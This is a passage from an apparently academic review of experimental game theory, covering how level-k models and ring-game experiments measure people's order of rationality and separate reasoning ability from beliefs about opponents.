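For example, suppose A must guess between 100 and 500 and aims for 1.5 times B's guess, while B must guess between 100 and 900 and aims for half of A's guess. For simplicity, assume each player's best reply is their multiplier times the guess they expect from the other player, or the nearest limit if that number is outside their range.

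| How A chooses | A's guess | Rounds of elimination it survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 500 | 1 |
| **Level 2** | 225 | 5 |
| **Level 3** | 375 | 3 |
| **One round of elimination, then equal weights** | 262.5 | 5 |
| **Equilibrium** | 150 | All |

A level-1 A expects B to guess 500 on average and aims at 750, but can guess no higher than 500. A level-1 B expects 300 and guesses 150, so a level-2 A guesses 225. A level-2 B expects 500 and guesses 250, so a level-3 A guesses 375. An A who first eliminates B's dominated guesses sees that B has no reason to guess above 250. If this A treats the numbers from 100 to 250 as equally likely, A expects 175 on average and guesses 262.5.

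The last column shows how much a player's level can differ from the highest order of rationality their guess allows. The level-2 guess is compatible with an order of up to 5, but the level-3 guess only with an order of up to 3. Ranking these two players by fitted level would therefore reverse their ranking by highest compatible order.

Each of the 88 participants played 16 such games without learning the results between games. Because the games differed so much, a participant's guesses formed a recognizable pattern. Forty-three participants matched a single rule's exact guesses in at least seven games, far more often than expected by chance, since each game allowed between 200 and 800 whole-number guesses.

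| Best-fitting rule | Participants |
|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 43 |
| **Level 2** | 20 |
| **Level 3** | 3 |
| **One round of elimination, then equal weights** | 5 |
| **Equilibrium** | 14 |
| **Best reply to the participants' actual guesses** | 3 |

This is good evidence that people who reason a few steps usually reply to an imagined choice and seldom eliminate dominated guesses first. The evidence is strongest for the 43 participants whose guesses matched a rule exactly. The other 45 fit less well, although all but 12 of them made strictly dominated guesses less than a fifth of the time, about half as often as someone guessing at random. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recorded which payoff information participants looked up.

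The levels in this table assume a uniform anchor, so someone at level 1 in all 16 games may simply have found the other player's reasoning unpredictable.

### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game with an obvious anchor and very simple best replies. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an additional 20 shekels.

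The best reply to 20 is 19, which pays 39 shekels. The best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, which is the best reply to 12. Nobody can undercut a request of 11, so the best reply to 11 is to request 20.

Every request is therefore a best reply to another request. The ten requests form a best-reply set, so elimination removes none of them and each is k-rationalizable for every k. A player can request 17 because they expect an 18 from someone who expects a 19 from someone who expects a 20 from someone who expects an 11, and so on around the cycle. Everyone in this chain is rational and believes, at every order, that the others are too.

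A request of 17 is therefore compatible with any order of rationality, as is naming 1 in the undercutting game. The same is true of the other nine requests, so we cannot infer participants' order of rationality from their requests alone.

If the anchor is 20, requests from 19 down to 11 correspond to levels 1 to 9. Arad and Rubinstein argue that 20 is the natural starting point because it is the largest sum and involves no risk. The choice of anchor also matters less than in guessing games. If the opponent is equally likely to make any of the ten requests, 19 is still the best reply, with an expected payoff of 21 shekels.

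Players also do not have to be certain that the others are exactly one level below them. Suppose a player thinks that a share q of the others will request 19 and the rest will request 20. Requesting 18 then yields 18 + 20q on average and requesting 19 yields 39 − 20q, so 18 is better than 19 when q is above 52.5 per cent.

Arad and Rubinstein gave this game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The table compares the students' requests with the symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which players choose at random.

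| Request | Level, anchor 20 | Equilibrium, per cent | Students, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **19** | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| **18** | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| **17** | 3 | 20 | 32 |
| **16** | 4 | 25 | 6 |
| **15** | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| **11 to 14** | 6 to 9 | 0 | 13 |

About three quarters of the students requested 17, 18 or 19. When Arad and Rubinstein asked for explanations, almost all students who had requested 18 or 19 described stepwise reasoning from 20, as did 77 per cent of those who had requested 17. Only one student described 16 as a fourth step, and nobody described a lower request as the result of five or more steps. Many of the students who had made those requests said they were guessing. The explanations are important evidence because students could have arrived at the same requests in other ways.

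A request of 17 earned the most against this group, averaging 23 shekels, compared with 22.4 for 16, 20.4 for 18 and 20 for 20. A student who predicted classmates' choices well could therefore have chosen 17 without starting from 20.

Even with 20 as the anchor, the level inferred from a request depends on the model. In the level-k model, only level 3 players request 17. Arad and Rubinstein also fitted a cognitive hierarchy model, with an average level of 2.36, in which all players at level 3 and above request 17.

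### Changing the game without changing the benchmark

Arad and Rubinstein wondered whether students stopped at three steps because each further step cost a shekel. In one variant, a player who chose any number below 20 received 17 shekels, plus the bonus if the number was one less than the other player's. Choosing 12 therefore cost no more than choosing 19. Another variant kept the original payments but also gave the bonus to a player who requested 20 when the other requested 11.

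| Version | Students | 17, per cent | 18, per cent | 19, per cent | 20, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 108 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| **Bonus for 20 against 11** | 72 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| **Same cost for every number below 20** | 53 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

Removing the extra cost did not lead students to take more steps. The most common choice in both variants was 19, which corresponds to level 1. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that the new rules drew attention to 20, so that more students expected others to choose it.

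The drop from level 3 to level 1 most plausibly reflects a change in what the students expected of each other. It cannot reflect a change in what rationality permits, because in all three versions every choice is a best reply to another, so the k-rationalizable sets are identical. Students who received different versions are also unlikely to have differed in their ability to reason, since they came from the same classes and most received a version at random.

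Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found a similarly limited number of steps in the original game, and repetition hardly changed it. Under time pressure, choices moved closer to the equilibrium, though Lindner and Sutter think this may be a coincidence. It seems more likely that hurried players pay less attention to 20 and that their requests do not reflect levels at all than that they reason further. The equilibrium puts half of all requests at 15 or 16, and reading those requests as levels 5 and 4 would imply that time pressure can deepen reasoning.

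### What a fitted level depends on

Researchers can try to estimate the anchor instead of assuming one. Ballester and colleagues did this with 1,146 guesses from 191 people who played guessing games with six different multipliers. The estimated anchors clustered around 100, 50, 40 and 80. The method assigned 55 per cent of the guesses to level 0 and 38 per cent to level 1, so more than half did not come from any estimated anchor.

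A single guess cannot identify both the anchor and the level. With a multiplier of 2/3, a guess of 32 is the level-1 choice if the anchor is 48 and the level-2 choice if the anchor is 72. It cannot be a level-3 choice, because the anchor would have to be 108, which is above the maximum of 100. k-rationalizability implies the same limit when players' pay depends on the squared distance between their guess and the target, since 32 survives two rounds of elimination but not three. If the anchor can be any number from 0 to 100, the possible level-k guesses are exactly the k-rationalizable ones, so any finer estimate of the level depends on the assumed anchor.

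A fitted level can still be useful for prediction. If the anchor is 50 and a person guesses 33 when the multiplier is 2/3, the level-k model predicts that the same person will guess 25 when the multiplier is 1/2. Such predictions can succeed, as shown by the participants who matched one rule across many of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games. But even if the person did guess 25, we would not know whether they were unable to reason further or saw no reason to.

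## Choice experiments: ring games

A guess of 32 can count as level 1 or level 2 depending on the assumed anchor, and in the 11–20 game every request is compatible with every order of rationality. Ring games avoid both problems because each role tests for a different order of rationality and the tests do not depend on an anchor.

### One role for each order

In a four-player ring game, each player's payoff depends on their own action and on the action of one other player, their neighbour. Player 4's neighbour is Player 3, Player 3's is Player 2, Player 2's is Player 1, and Player 1's is Player 4. Player 1 has a dominant action, so they can ignore what Player 4 does.

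The table shows a game from Cerigioni and colleagues, with the payoffs divided by ten. Kneeland used the same kind of game in her 2015 experiment. She numbers the players in the opposite direction, but here each player's number matches the order that the role tests for.

| Player and action | Neighbour chooses a | Neighbour chooses b | Neighbour chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, a** | 12 | 16 | 14 |
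| **Player 1, b** | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| **Player 1, c** | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| **Player 2, a** | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| **Player 2, b** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **Player 2, c** | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| **Player 3, a** | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| **Player 3, b** | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| **Player 3, c** | 0 | 16 | 18 |
| **Player 4, a** | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| **Player 4, b** | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| **Player 4, c** | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The first round of elimination removes only Player 1's b and c, because every action of the other players is a best reply to some action of their neighbour. In the second round, Player 2 must expect Player 1 to choose a, and so chooses a for a payoff of 20. In the third round, Player 3 expects Player 2 to choose a, and so chooses b. In the fourth round, Player 4 expects Player 3 to choose b, and so chooses a.

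All of Player k's actions therefore survive k − 1 rounds, and only one, the solution action, survives k rounds. Anyone who chooses a different action as Player k has an order of rationality below k, wherever their reasoning started.

We learn much less when a participant chooses the solution action. Suppose the participant thinks the neighbour's actions are all equally likely. The best choices are then a as Player 2, b as Player 3 and a as Player 4, which are all solution actions. This participant would pass all four tests without looking at anyone else's payoffs.

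### Kneeland's identifying assumption

To identify such participants, Kneeland had everyone play two ring games that differ only in Player 1's payoffs. Player 1's dominant action is a in Game 1 and c in Game 2, which changes the solution action in every other role. In Game 2, Player 2's best reply to c is b, Player 3's best reply to b is a, and Player 4's best reply to a is c.

Kneeland then assumed that a player whose order is exactly k does not react to payoffs that are k or more steps away around the ring. A neighbour's payoffs are one step away, so a player of order 1 ignores them. A player of order 2 considers them but ignores the payoffs of the neighbour's neighbour. Each order therefore has its own pattern of choices, which the table lists with the choice in Game 1 first.

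| Exact order | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a, c | Same in both | Same in both | Same in both |
| **2** | a, c | a, b | Same in both | Same in both |
| **3** | a, c | a, b | b, a | Same in both |
| **4 or higher** | a, c | a, b | b, a | a, c |

Jin (2016), in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, explains that this amounts to assuming players think an irrational person's choices do not depend on that person's own payoffs. A level-0 player who chooses at random satisfies this, so Kneeland's assumption is weaker than a uniform anchor. But it excludes a participant who expects an irrational neighbour to make mistakes that depend on the payoffs, for example by always choosing the action with the second-highest total.

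As in the two-by-two game, the choices do not show whether a participant is certain or merely confident. With the payoffs above, a participant who is only 90 per cent sure that Player 1 will choose the dominant action also switches from a to b as Player 2.

### What Kneeland found

Kneeland's 116 participants played both games in all four roles, with new partners each time. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on each choice and learned no results until the end, when they received the dollar payoff from one randomly chosen game. For 36 of them, the payoff tables appeared on the screen in random order.

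Kneeland assigned each participant to the order whose pattern required the fewest changes to their eight choices, or the lowest of these orders if several tied. Participants who were more than one change away from every pattern were assigned order 0. For example, nine participants made the solution choices as Players 1, 2 and 4, but chose b in both games as Player 3. Changing one choice would give them the pattern for either order 2 or order 4, so they count as order 2.

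| Order | Participants with exactly this order | Participants with at least this order | Share reported by Kneeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 7 | 116 | |
| **1** | 27 | 109 | 93 per cent |
| **2** | 31 | 82 | 71 per cent |
| **3** | 25 | 51 | 44 per cent |
| **4** | 26 | 26 | 22 per cent |

The individual choices in Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) show that 79 of the 116 participants matched a pattern exactly. Only 40 of the 6,561 possible combinations of eight choices match a pattern, so someone choosing at random would have a less than 1 per cent chance of matching one. The patterns therefore reflect a real regularity in how these participants chose.

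The choices also show why two games were necessary. Jin calculated that 83 per cent of the 80 participants who saw the tables in a fixed order chose the solution action as Player 4 in Game 1, but only 41 per cent did in Game 2. In Game 1, the solution actions of Players 2, 3 and 4 also have the highest average payoff. Of the 16 participants who matched the pattern for order 1 exactly, 13 always chose the action with the highest average payoff, as a level-1 player with a uniform anchor would.

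### Changing the payoffs

If the method measures how far people reason, payoff changes that do not alter the k-rationalizable sets should not affect the results much. Jin tested this with students at Berkeley. In one pair of games, played by 96 students, the solution actions of Players 2, 3 and 4 never had the highest average payoff. The distribution of orders did not differ significantly from Kneeland's, and over 40 per cent of students reached order 3.

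Another 96 students played a pair of games, and only 10 per cent of these students reached order 3. In one of the games, these solution actions had the lowest average payoffs and included a payoff of zero. In that game, 99 per cent chose the dominant action as Player 1, but only 45 per cent chose the best reply to it as Player 2. A student certain of Player 1's choice needs to look at only one column of the table, and the zero is in a different column. The students who avoided the zero either doubted that Player 1 would choose the dominant action or had not thought about what Player 1 would choose.

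Many of Jin's students also fitted no pattern. In the two groups, 17 and 35 per cent chose the dominant action as Player 1 but made choices that were more than one change away from every order's predictions. Kneeland had only one such participant among the 80. In roles beyond their assigned order, participants made the same choice in both games more than 80 per cent of the time in Kneeland's data, but less than 60 per cent in both of Jin's groups. Time pressure may have contributed, because Jin allowed at most 60 seconds for each choice.

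Zhao (2021), in *Essays on Strategic Sophistication*, reports an experiment run with Charles Sprenger in which the same 200 people played both Kneeland's games and a changed version. In the changed version, which had the same k-rationalizable sets, Players 2, 3 and 4 each had a tempting action that was not the solution action but paid the most on average and never paid zero.

| Order | Kneeland's participants, per cent | Zhao's participants, Kneeland's games, per cent | Zhao's participants, changed games, per cent |
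|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6 | 7 | 29 |
| **1** | 23 | 24.5 | 55 |
| **2** | 27 | 37 | 9.5 |
| **3** | 22 | 13 | 6.5 |
| **4** | 22 | 18.5 | 0 |

The results for Kneeland's games were close to the original results. In the changed games, 95 per cent of participants still chose the dominant action as Player 1, so most had not simply become confused. But as Player 4, 80 per cent chose the tempting action both times. Only 27.5 per cent of participants received the same order in both versions, and the correlation between the two orders across all participants was 0.11.

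These results are consistent if each is read as an upper bound on a person's order of rationality. If that order is the same in every game, it cannot be higher than the lowest bound from any game, so the changed games give the more accurate estimate, and Kneeland's games made people look more sophisticated than they were. But the order may vary between games, because it describes beliefs about particular players in a particular situation, and a person may trust a neighbour's rationality in one game and doubt it in another.

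Before the experiment, Zhao and Sprenger predicted that the tempting actions would attract people. They classified participants by a rule in which the lowest type chooses the tempting action, the next type replies to a neighbour who does so, and so on. When they applied this rule to the changed games, the correlation with the orders from Kneeland's games rose to 0.35. The rule uses the tempting action as an anchor, so the improvement came from restoring the kind of assumption that ring games were meant to avoid.

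Kneeland's assumption also requires people to choose consistently. According to Cerigioni and colleagues, Wooyoung Lim and Siyang Xiong had people play her ring games several times, and up to 77 per cent changed an action at least once when the assumption implied they should not.

### E-ring games

Cerigioni and colleagues suspect that ring games prompt the reasoning they are meant to measure. Player 4 has to think about Player 3, who has to think about Player 2, who has to think about Player 1. A participant who simply follows the payoff tables from one player to the next reaches the dominant action and can work backwards from there.

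E-ring games are designed to make this path harder to see while still testing for every order from 1 to 4. A sender and a receiver each get one or two messages, and the receiver gets either the same number as the sender or one more. Players know only their own number, which determines their payoffs. If the other player's number could be either one or two, both are equally likely.

| Role | Possible opponents | Rounds until one action is left |
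|---|---|---|
| **Sender with two messages** | Receiver with two | 1 |
| **Receiver with two messages** | Sender with one or two | 2 |
| **Sender with one message** | Receiver with one or two | 3 |
| **Receiver with one message** | Sender with one | 4 |

A sender with two messages has a dominant action. A receiver with two messages must consider both this sender and a sender with one message, whose best choice takes three rounds to find. In Cerigioni and colleagues' example, the receiver can find the best reply in the second round because the sender with one message has a dominated action. Once the receiver rules out that action, the same reply is best whichever remaining action that sender chooses.

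In an experiment by Cerigioni and colleagues, 229 engineering students in Madrid played e-ring games, ring games, a pair of two-player games with four actions per player, and guessing games. For each kind of game, the researchers recorded the highest order of rationality consistent with all of a student's choices, without using Kneeland's assumption.

| Game | Students with a measured order of 2 or more | Share of all students, per cent |
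|---|---|---|
| **Guessing game, two thirds of the average** | 207 | 90 |
| **Two players, four actions each** | 164 | 72 |
| **E-ring games** | 139 | 61 |
| **Guessing game, one third of the average** | 118 | 52 |
| **Ring games** | 116 | 51 |

The same students thus appear far more sophisticated in some games than in others. The two guessing games show how this can happen without any change in reasoning. A student who expects an average of 50 guesses 33 when the multiplier is two thirds, and that guess survives two rounds of elimination as Cerigioni and colleagues count them. When the multiplier is one third, the same student guesses 17, which survives only one round.

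The evidence that ring games prompt reasoning is mixed. Among 48 students who had an order of at most 1 in at least two of the other three games (the four-action games and the two guessing games), 21 per cent reached order 4 in the ring games and 8 per cent did in the e-ring games. Students' measured order in the e-ring games was also 9.8 per cent higher on average if they had already played the ring games. General practice is unlikely to explain this, because playing the e-ring games first did not raise results in the ring games. But in the whole group, fewer students reached order 2 in the ring games than in the e-ring games, so if the ring games did prompt reasoning, they did not do so for everyone.

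### Rational players and players who follow a method

When a participant's choices change between Game 1 and Game 2 in a way that fits no order, Kneeland's rule treats the change as an error. Friedenberg and Kneeland use such changes to study what people believe about players they do not trust to be rational. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2016), Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland had already considered people whose ability to reason about others goes further than their belief in others' rationality.

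Friedenberg and Kneeland call a player "strategic" if the player has some method for choosing. Maximizing expected payoff is one method, so every rational player is strategic, but there are others. For example, a player whose lucky number is 6 might choose any action that could pay exactly 6. We can count orders of belief in methods as we do orders of rationality. A player with a method order of 2 follows a method and believes that the others do too. The method order is never lower than the order of rationality. If it is higher, the player can reason about others beyond the point where belief in their rationality stops, so an inability to reason further cannot explain why that belief stops there.

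Their two-player example again uses two games. Player 1 has the same four rows of payoffs in both games, but under different labels.

| Player 1's label in Game 1 | Label in Game 2 | Pays against a | Against b | Against c | Against d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | d | 17 | 15 | 18 | 16 |
| **b** | b | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| **c** | a | 6 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| **d** | c | 12 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Player 2's payoffs are identical in the two games.

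| Player 1's choice | Player 2 gets from a | From b | From c | From d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| **b** | 14 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| **c** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| **d** | 18 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

If Player 2 is certain that Player 1 is rational, Player 2 expects Player 1 to choose the dominant row, which is *a* in Game 1 and *d* in Game 2. Player 2's best replies are *b* in Game 1 and *a* in Game 2.

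Suppose instead that Player 2 thinks Player 1 is rational with probability 4/5 and otherwise follows the lucky-number method. The row that can pay 6 is c in Game 1 and a in Game 2. In Game 1, Player 2 expects 4/5 × 14 + 1/5 × 20 = 15.2 from d and 13.2 from b, so Player 2 chooses d. In Game 2, a is still best, with an expected payoff of 16.

Finally, suppose Player 2 thinks Player 1 has no method. Player 1's choice then cannot depend on the payoffs, so Player 2 has the same belief and makes the same choice in both games. For example, if Player 2 expects b, the best reply is c in both games.

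| Player 2's choices in Games 1 and 2 | Highest possible order of rationality | Lowest possible method order |
|---|---|---|
| **b, a** | At least 2 | 2 |
| **d, a** | 1 | 2 |
| **The same action twice** | 1 | 1 |

Kneeland's original assumption rules out a player of order 1 who chooses d and then a, because this player reacts to the neighbour's payoffs. Here, those choices show that Player 2 has thought about Player 1's method but isn't sure that method is rational.

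### How many people reason further about methods

Friedenberg and Kneeland extended the example to four-player ring games and ran them online with 295 undergraduates at University College London. For each student, they recorded the highest order of rationality and the lowest method order consistent with the student's choices. They set aside 27 students who chose a dominated action and one who fitted no method order. The next table shows the other 267.

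| Lowest method order | Order of rationality at most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 | 4 or more possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 39 | – | – | – |
| **2** | 36 | 21 | – | – |
| **3** | 17 | 17 | 4 | – |
| **4** | 40 | 46 | 3 | 44 |

The method order was higher than the order of rationality for 159 students (60 per cent). The true share may be larger, because the comparison uses each student's highest possible order of rationality and lowest possible method order. Half of the students had a method order of 4, although about half made choices that ruled out an order of rationality above 1.

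This conclusion assumes that the students chose deliberately. A single careless choice as Player 4 can raise a student's method order to 4. Friedenberg and Kneeland therefore randomly assigned about half of the students to a comparison version, which rearranged Player 1's payoffs but left the other players' payoffs and the solution unchanged. Random errors should produce the same choices in both versions. But among students with a method order of at least 2, 28 per cent chose c and then a as Player 2 in the main version, and only 1 per cent did so in the comparison version. The differences for Players 3 and 4 were not statistically significant, so the evidence against random errors comes mainly from the choices students made as Player 2.

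Doubting other people's rationality also raised expected earnings. Among students with a method order of 4, those whose order of rationality was lower had expected earnings of £14.61 on average, compared with £13.31 for those who made the solution choice in every role. Some of the students in the first group may have been able to work out the solution but rightly expected that others would not follow it. Other experimenters have tested ability more directly with ring games that people play in sequence or against computers.

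### Beliefs in simple rules

A method can be almost anything, so believing that others follow one leaves many choices open. Friedenberg and Kneeland also tested a narrower model, in which people think a neighbour is either rational or follows a simple rule based on the neighbour's own payoffs. People in this model assign higher probability to a neighbour's action if its maximum, minimum and total payoffs are all higher. In the two-player example, all three criteria rank Player 1's rows in the order the table lists them.

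This model explains how the same confidence in others can produce different measured orders. Suppose Player 2 gives Player 1's best row a probability of 0.85, the second-best 0.10 and the third-best 0.05. In the main version, Player 2 chooses c in Game 1 because it has an expected payoff of 14.65, compared with 14.1 for b, and the measured order is 1. In the comparison version, Player 1's second-best row in Game 1 is d instead of b. Player 2 now expects 14.7 from b and 13.35 from c, so Player 2 makes the solution choice in both games and the measured order is 2.

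In the main version, the solution choices are best only if Player 2 gives the dominant action a probability of at least 0.77. In the comparison version, 0.58 can be enough. As the model predicts, fewer students reached a measured order of 4 in the main version (11 per cent) than in the comparison version (22 per cent).

Of the students who avoided dominated actions, 88 per cent fitted the model. The test is fairly demanding because it excludes about three quarters of Player 2's possible pairs of choices. Among students with a method order of at least 2, only 6 per cent chose an excluded pair as Player 2 in one version, and 1 per cent did in the other.

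The model also fits the earlier experiments. As Player 2, 76 per cent of rational participants made the solution choices in Kneeland's games, where those choices require the least confidence, but fewer than 18 per cent did in Zhao's changed games, where they require the most. About 40 per cent of Zhao's participants instead chose a and then c as Player 2. Kneeland's rule does not account for this pair, but it is a best reply for someone who thinks the neighbour may be following a simple rule.

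Friedenberg and Kneeland designed the payoffs so that the criteria of highest maximum, highest minimum and highest total would agree for Players 1, 2 and 3. Their data therefore cannot show which of these criteria people expect others to use.

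## Experiments that separate ability from beliefs about others

A ring-game player with a measured order of 2 may be unable to reason further, or may doubt that the other players have done so. Experimenters have tried to separate these explanations by changing either players' beliefs about their opponents or their own understanding of the game, while keeping the other fixed.

### Opponents of different sophistication

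In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) asked 329 students in New York and Vancouver to guess two thirds of the average guess in a group of eight. The closest guess won $10. Some students played against one another, some against seven economics graduate students trained in such games who had guessed a few days earlier, and some against seven computers that picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random.

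| Opponents | Students | Average guess | Median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random computers** | 85 | 34.3 | 33 |
| **Other undergraduates** | 91 | 35.1 | 33 |
| **Graduate students** | 99 | 28.6 | 27 |

About 10 per cent of those who faced the graduates guessed below 1, and nobody who faced other undergraduates did.

Students playing against the random computers don't need beliefs about how anyone else reasons. The seven computers' guesses average 50, so a student who guesses g can expect a target of (350 + g)/12, which equals g when g is 31.8. Only 49 per cent of students guessed between 30 and 37. Agranov and colleagues conclude that about half of the students could not take even one step of reasoning, though some of them may have understood the problem but got the arithmetic wrong.

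The remaining 54 students made eight guesses each, one for every mix of seven other players, from all computers to all graduates. As the number of graduates rose, 23 students lowered their guesses, from an average of 34.3 to 16.2. Another 24 raised and lowered their guesses without a pattern, five never changed their guess and two raised it. The answer sheet listed the mixes in order, which may have led students to think their guesses should move in one direction, but nearly half of them did not guess that way.

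The ability of those 23 students cannot have changed from one line of the answer sheet to the next, so their beliefs about their opponents must have lowered their guesses. Their guesses against the computers understated how far they could reason. But we do not know their limit, because 16 is about the right guess for someone who expects the graduates to average 25. To find the limit, an experimenter needs opponents whom players have no reason to underestimate.

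### Rational computer opponents

Chen, Fong and Lin (2024), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, programmed computer opponents and told participants that the computers try to earn as much as possible, believe that every participant does the same, and believe that every participant believes this about the computers. Anyone who accepts this description can attribute an order of 3 to the computers, and so has no reason to stop before order 4. Participants also have no reason to be generous, since a computer gains nothing from it.

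The 293 participants, students in Taiwan, played ring games and two-player guessing games. In the guessing games, each player's pay fell as their guess got further from a multiple of the other player's guess, so strict dominance applies. Participants played every game twice, once against the computers and once against choices that other participants had made when facing the computers. The table shows how many participants had each measured order.

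| Measured order | Ring games, computers | Ring games, human choices | Guessing games, computers | Guessing games, human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 6 | 43 | 39 |
| **1** | 119 | 147 | 112 | 140 |
| **2** | 73 | 78 | 32 | 55 |
| **3** | 25 | 19 | 18 | 12 |
| **4 or more** | 74 | 43 | 88 | 47 |

When participants played against computers, the share of them at order 4 rose from 15 to 25 per cent in the ring games and from 16 to 30 per cent in the guessing games. Doubts about other people had evidently held some participants back. But at least 70 per cent still fell short of order 4 in each kind of game, which such doubts cannot explain.

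These measurements are noisy. If everyone reasons as well as they can against the computers, nobody should have a higher measured order against human choices. In the ring games, 103 participants had a higher measured order against the computers, but 50 had a lower one. Some of those 50 probably made choices that survived extra rounds of elimination by luck.

Other participants seem to have deliberately played below their ability. Against the human choices, the solution action was not always the most profitable. Twenty-five participants with a measured order of 2 or 3 departed from the solution exactly where doing so was more profitable, and 18 of them had an order of 3 or 4 against the computers. The numbers are small, but we would expect this pattern from people who can find the solution and know that others will not follow it.

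The main weakness of this design is that the instructions may teach participants the reasoning that the experiment is supposed to measure. A participant who reads that the computer believes that everyone wants to earn as much as possible has a fair hint about how to proceed. Chen and colleagues avoided telling participants what the computers would choose, because that would have been more like coaching. They accept that their wording might still help some people and confuse others. They suggest giving the same instructions to people who then play against humans, but they did not run this test.

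The share of participants who guessed 1, the only number that survives every round, was 13 to 16 percentage points higher against the computers. Other guesses did not differ significantly between the two kinds of opponent. When the multiplier is 2/3, the instructions justify believing only that the computer will guess at most 30, and any guess up to 20 can be a good reply to that. So many of those who guessed 1 had probably worked out that the reasoning leads to 1. They may have been able to do so all along, or the instructions may have shown them how, and the guesses fit either explanation.

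### Whether a person's order carries over between games

If limited ability explains low orders, the same people should have low orders in different games. Georganas, Healy and Weber tested this with undercutting games and two-player guessing games. Chen and colleagues report that only 27.3 per cent of the participants played at the same level in both. They suspected that ability was stable but that varying beliefs about opponents had hidden it.

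In their own data, 38.2 per cent of participants had the same measured order in the ring games and the guessing games when they faced computers, compared with 32.8 per cent expected by chance. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. When participants faced human choices, the share was 41.3 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent expected by chance. They concluded that a person's order is stable across games once beliefs are controlled for.

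This contrast depends on how one calculates chance agreement. Their two figures match what we get by drawing both orders from a single distribution, that of each participant's lower measured order. But the ring games and the guessing games have different distributions, as the table shows. If we draw each order from its own column, chance agreement is only 26.5 per cent with computers and 31.9 per cent with human choices, and the actual shares are 12 and 9 points higher. By this standard, orders carry over to some extent in both cases, and the computers make little difference.

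Most of the agreement between the ring games and the guessing games comes from participants at the two ends of the scale. Of the 74 participants with an order of 4 in the ring games against computers, 52 also reached order 4 in the guessing games. Of the 73 with an order of 2, only five had the same order in the guessing games, and 39 had an order of 1.

Chen and colleagues also compared participants in pairs to see whether the one with the higher order in one kind of game also had the higher order in the other. If the two orders were unrelated, about as many pairs would reverse their ranking as keep it. For every 100 pairs that kept their ranking, 32 reversed it among participants who faced the computers first, and 53 among those who faced human choices first. This supports the idea that controlling beliefs makes people more consistent.

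However, when the participants who had started with the computers moved on to human choices, only 27 pairs switched for every 100 that did not. They were no less consistent when they no longer faced rational opponents. Practice could explain this, or they may have learned a method from the instructions and kept using it.

Other evidence also suggests that the measured orders partly reflect ability. When people played against computers, each additional correct answer on a three-question test of whether they check their first intuition was associated with an order 0.57 higher in the guessing games and 0.30 higher in the ring games. Short-term memory made no significant difference.

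### Ring games played in sequence

Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, changed what players need to believe without describing their opponents' rationality. In her sequential ring games, one player, say Player 2, moves after seeing what the others have done. Player 3 still has to work out Player 1's dominant action, Player 2's reply to it, and the best reply to that. But Player 3 no longer needs to believe that Player 2 thinks Player 1 is rational, because Player 2 will see what Player 1 does. Player 3 now needs only an order of 2 to make the solution choice.

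A person with an order of 2 in the ordinary games who makes the solution choice as Player 3 in the sequential games could follow the reasoning all along, while one who still fails has probably reached a limit. Choices as Player 4 distinguish the same two groups among people with an order of 3.

Jin analysed the choices of 179 students at Berkeley, who played 24 roles each in random order.

| Order in the ordinary games | Students | Limited by ability | Limited by belief | Unclear |
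|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 50 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| **3** | 39 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

The two explanations, limited ability and beliefs about others, are about equally common. Among students with an order of 2, those whom Jin classified as limited by belief did much better on the same three-question test than those classified as limited by ability, which suggests that the classification reflects a real difference. Among students with an order of 3, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. "Ability" here means what a student could do in 60 seconds without taking notes.

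Jin notes that the sequential games may be easier to think about, since people can naturally start their reasoning with a player who moves second. If so, she has undercounted the students with limited ability. Her payoffs also differ between the ordinary and the sequential games, and earlier ring-game experiments showed that changing the payoffs alone can shift people's measured orders.

Doubts can also multiply along the ring. With Jin's payoffs, a student in the role of Player 3 may need to be 58 per cent sure of Player 2's action, depending on which other action seems likely. A student who is 75 per cent sure that Player 1 will choose the dominant action, and 75 per cent sure that Player 2 will reply correctly, is only about 56 per cent sure that both will happen. This student could follow every step of the reasoning and still be classified as limited by ability. Such doubts would be unfounded,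 since at least 93 per cent of students chose correctly in each of those roles, but the students did not know that.

### When another step costs more than it is worth

The designs so far treat ability as a fixed limit. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) propose that the limit depends on the stakes. Each step of reasoning k has a cost c(k), which reflects how hard the person finds it, and a value v(k), which depends only on the game's payoffs. The person takes another step as long as its value is at least its cost, so their limit is the first k for which c(k) ≤ v(k) but c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

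Suppose Ann's first four steps of reasoning take 1, 2, 4 and 7 units of effort, and every later step takes 1 because by then she has seen the pattern. If each step is worth 5 units to her, she stops after three because the fourth takes 7. She looks only one step ahead, so she doesn't know that the fifth would take just 1. If each step is worth 8, she takes the fourth step and then continues to the end.

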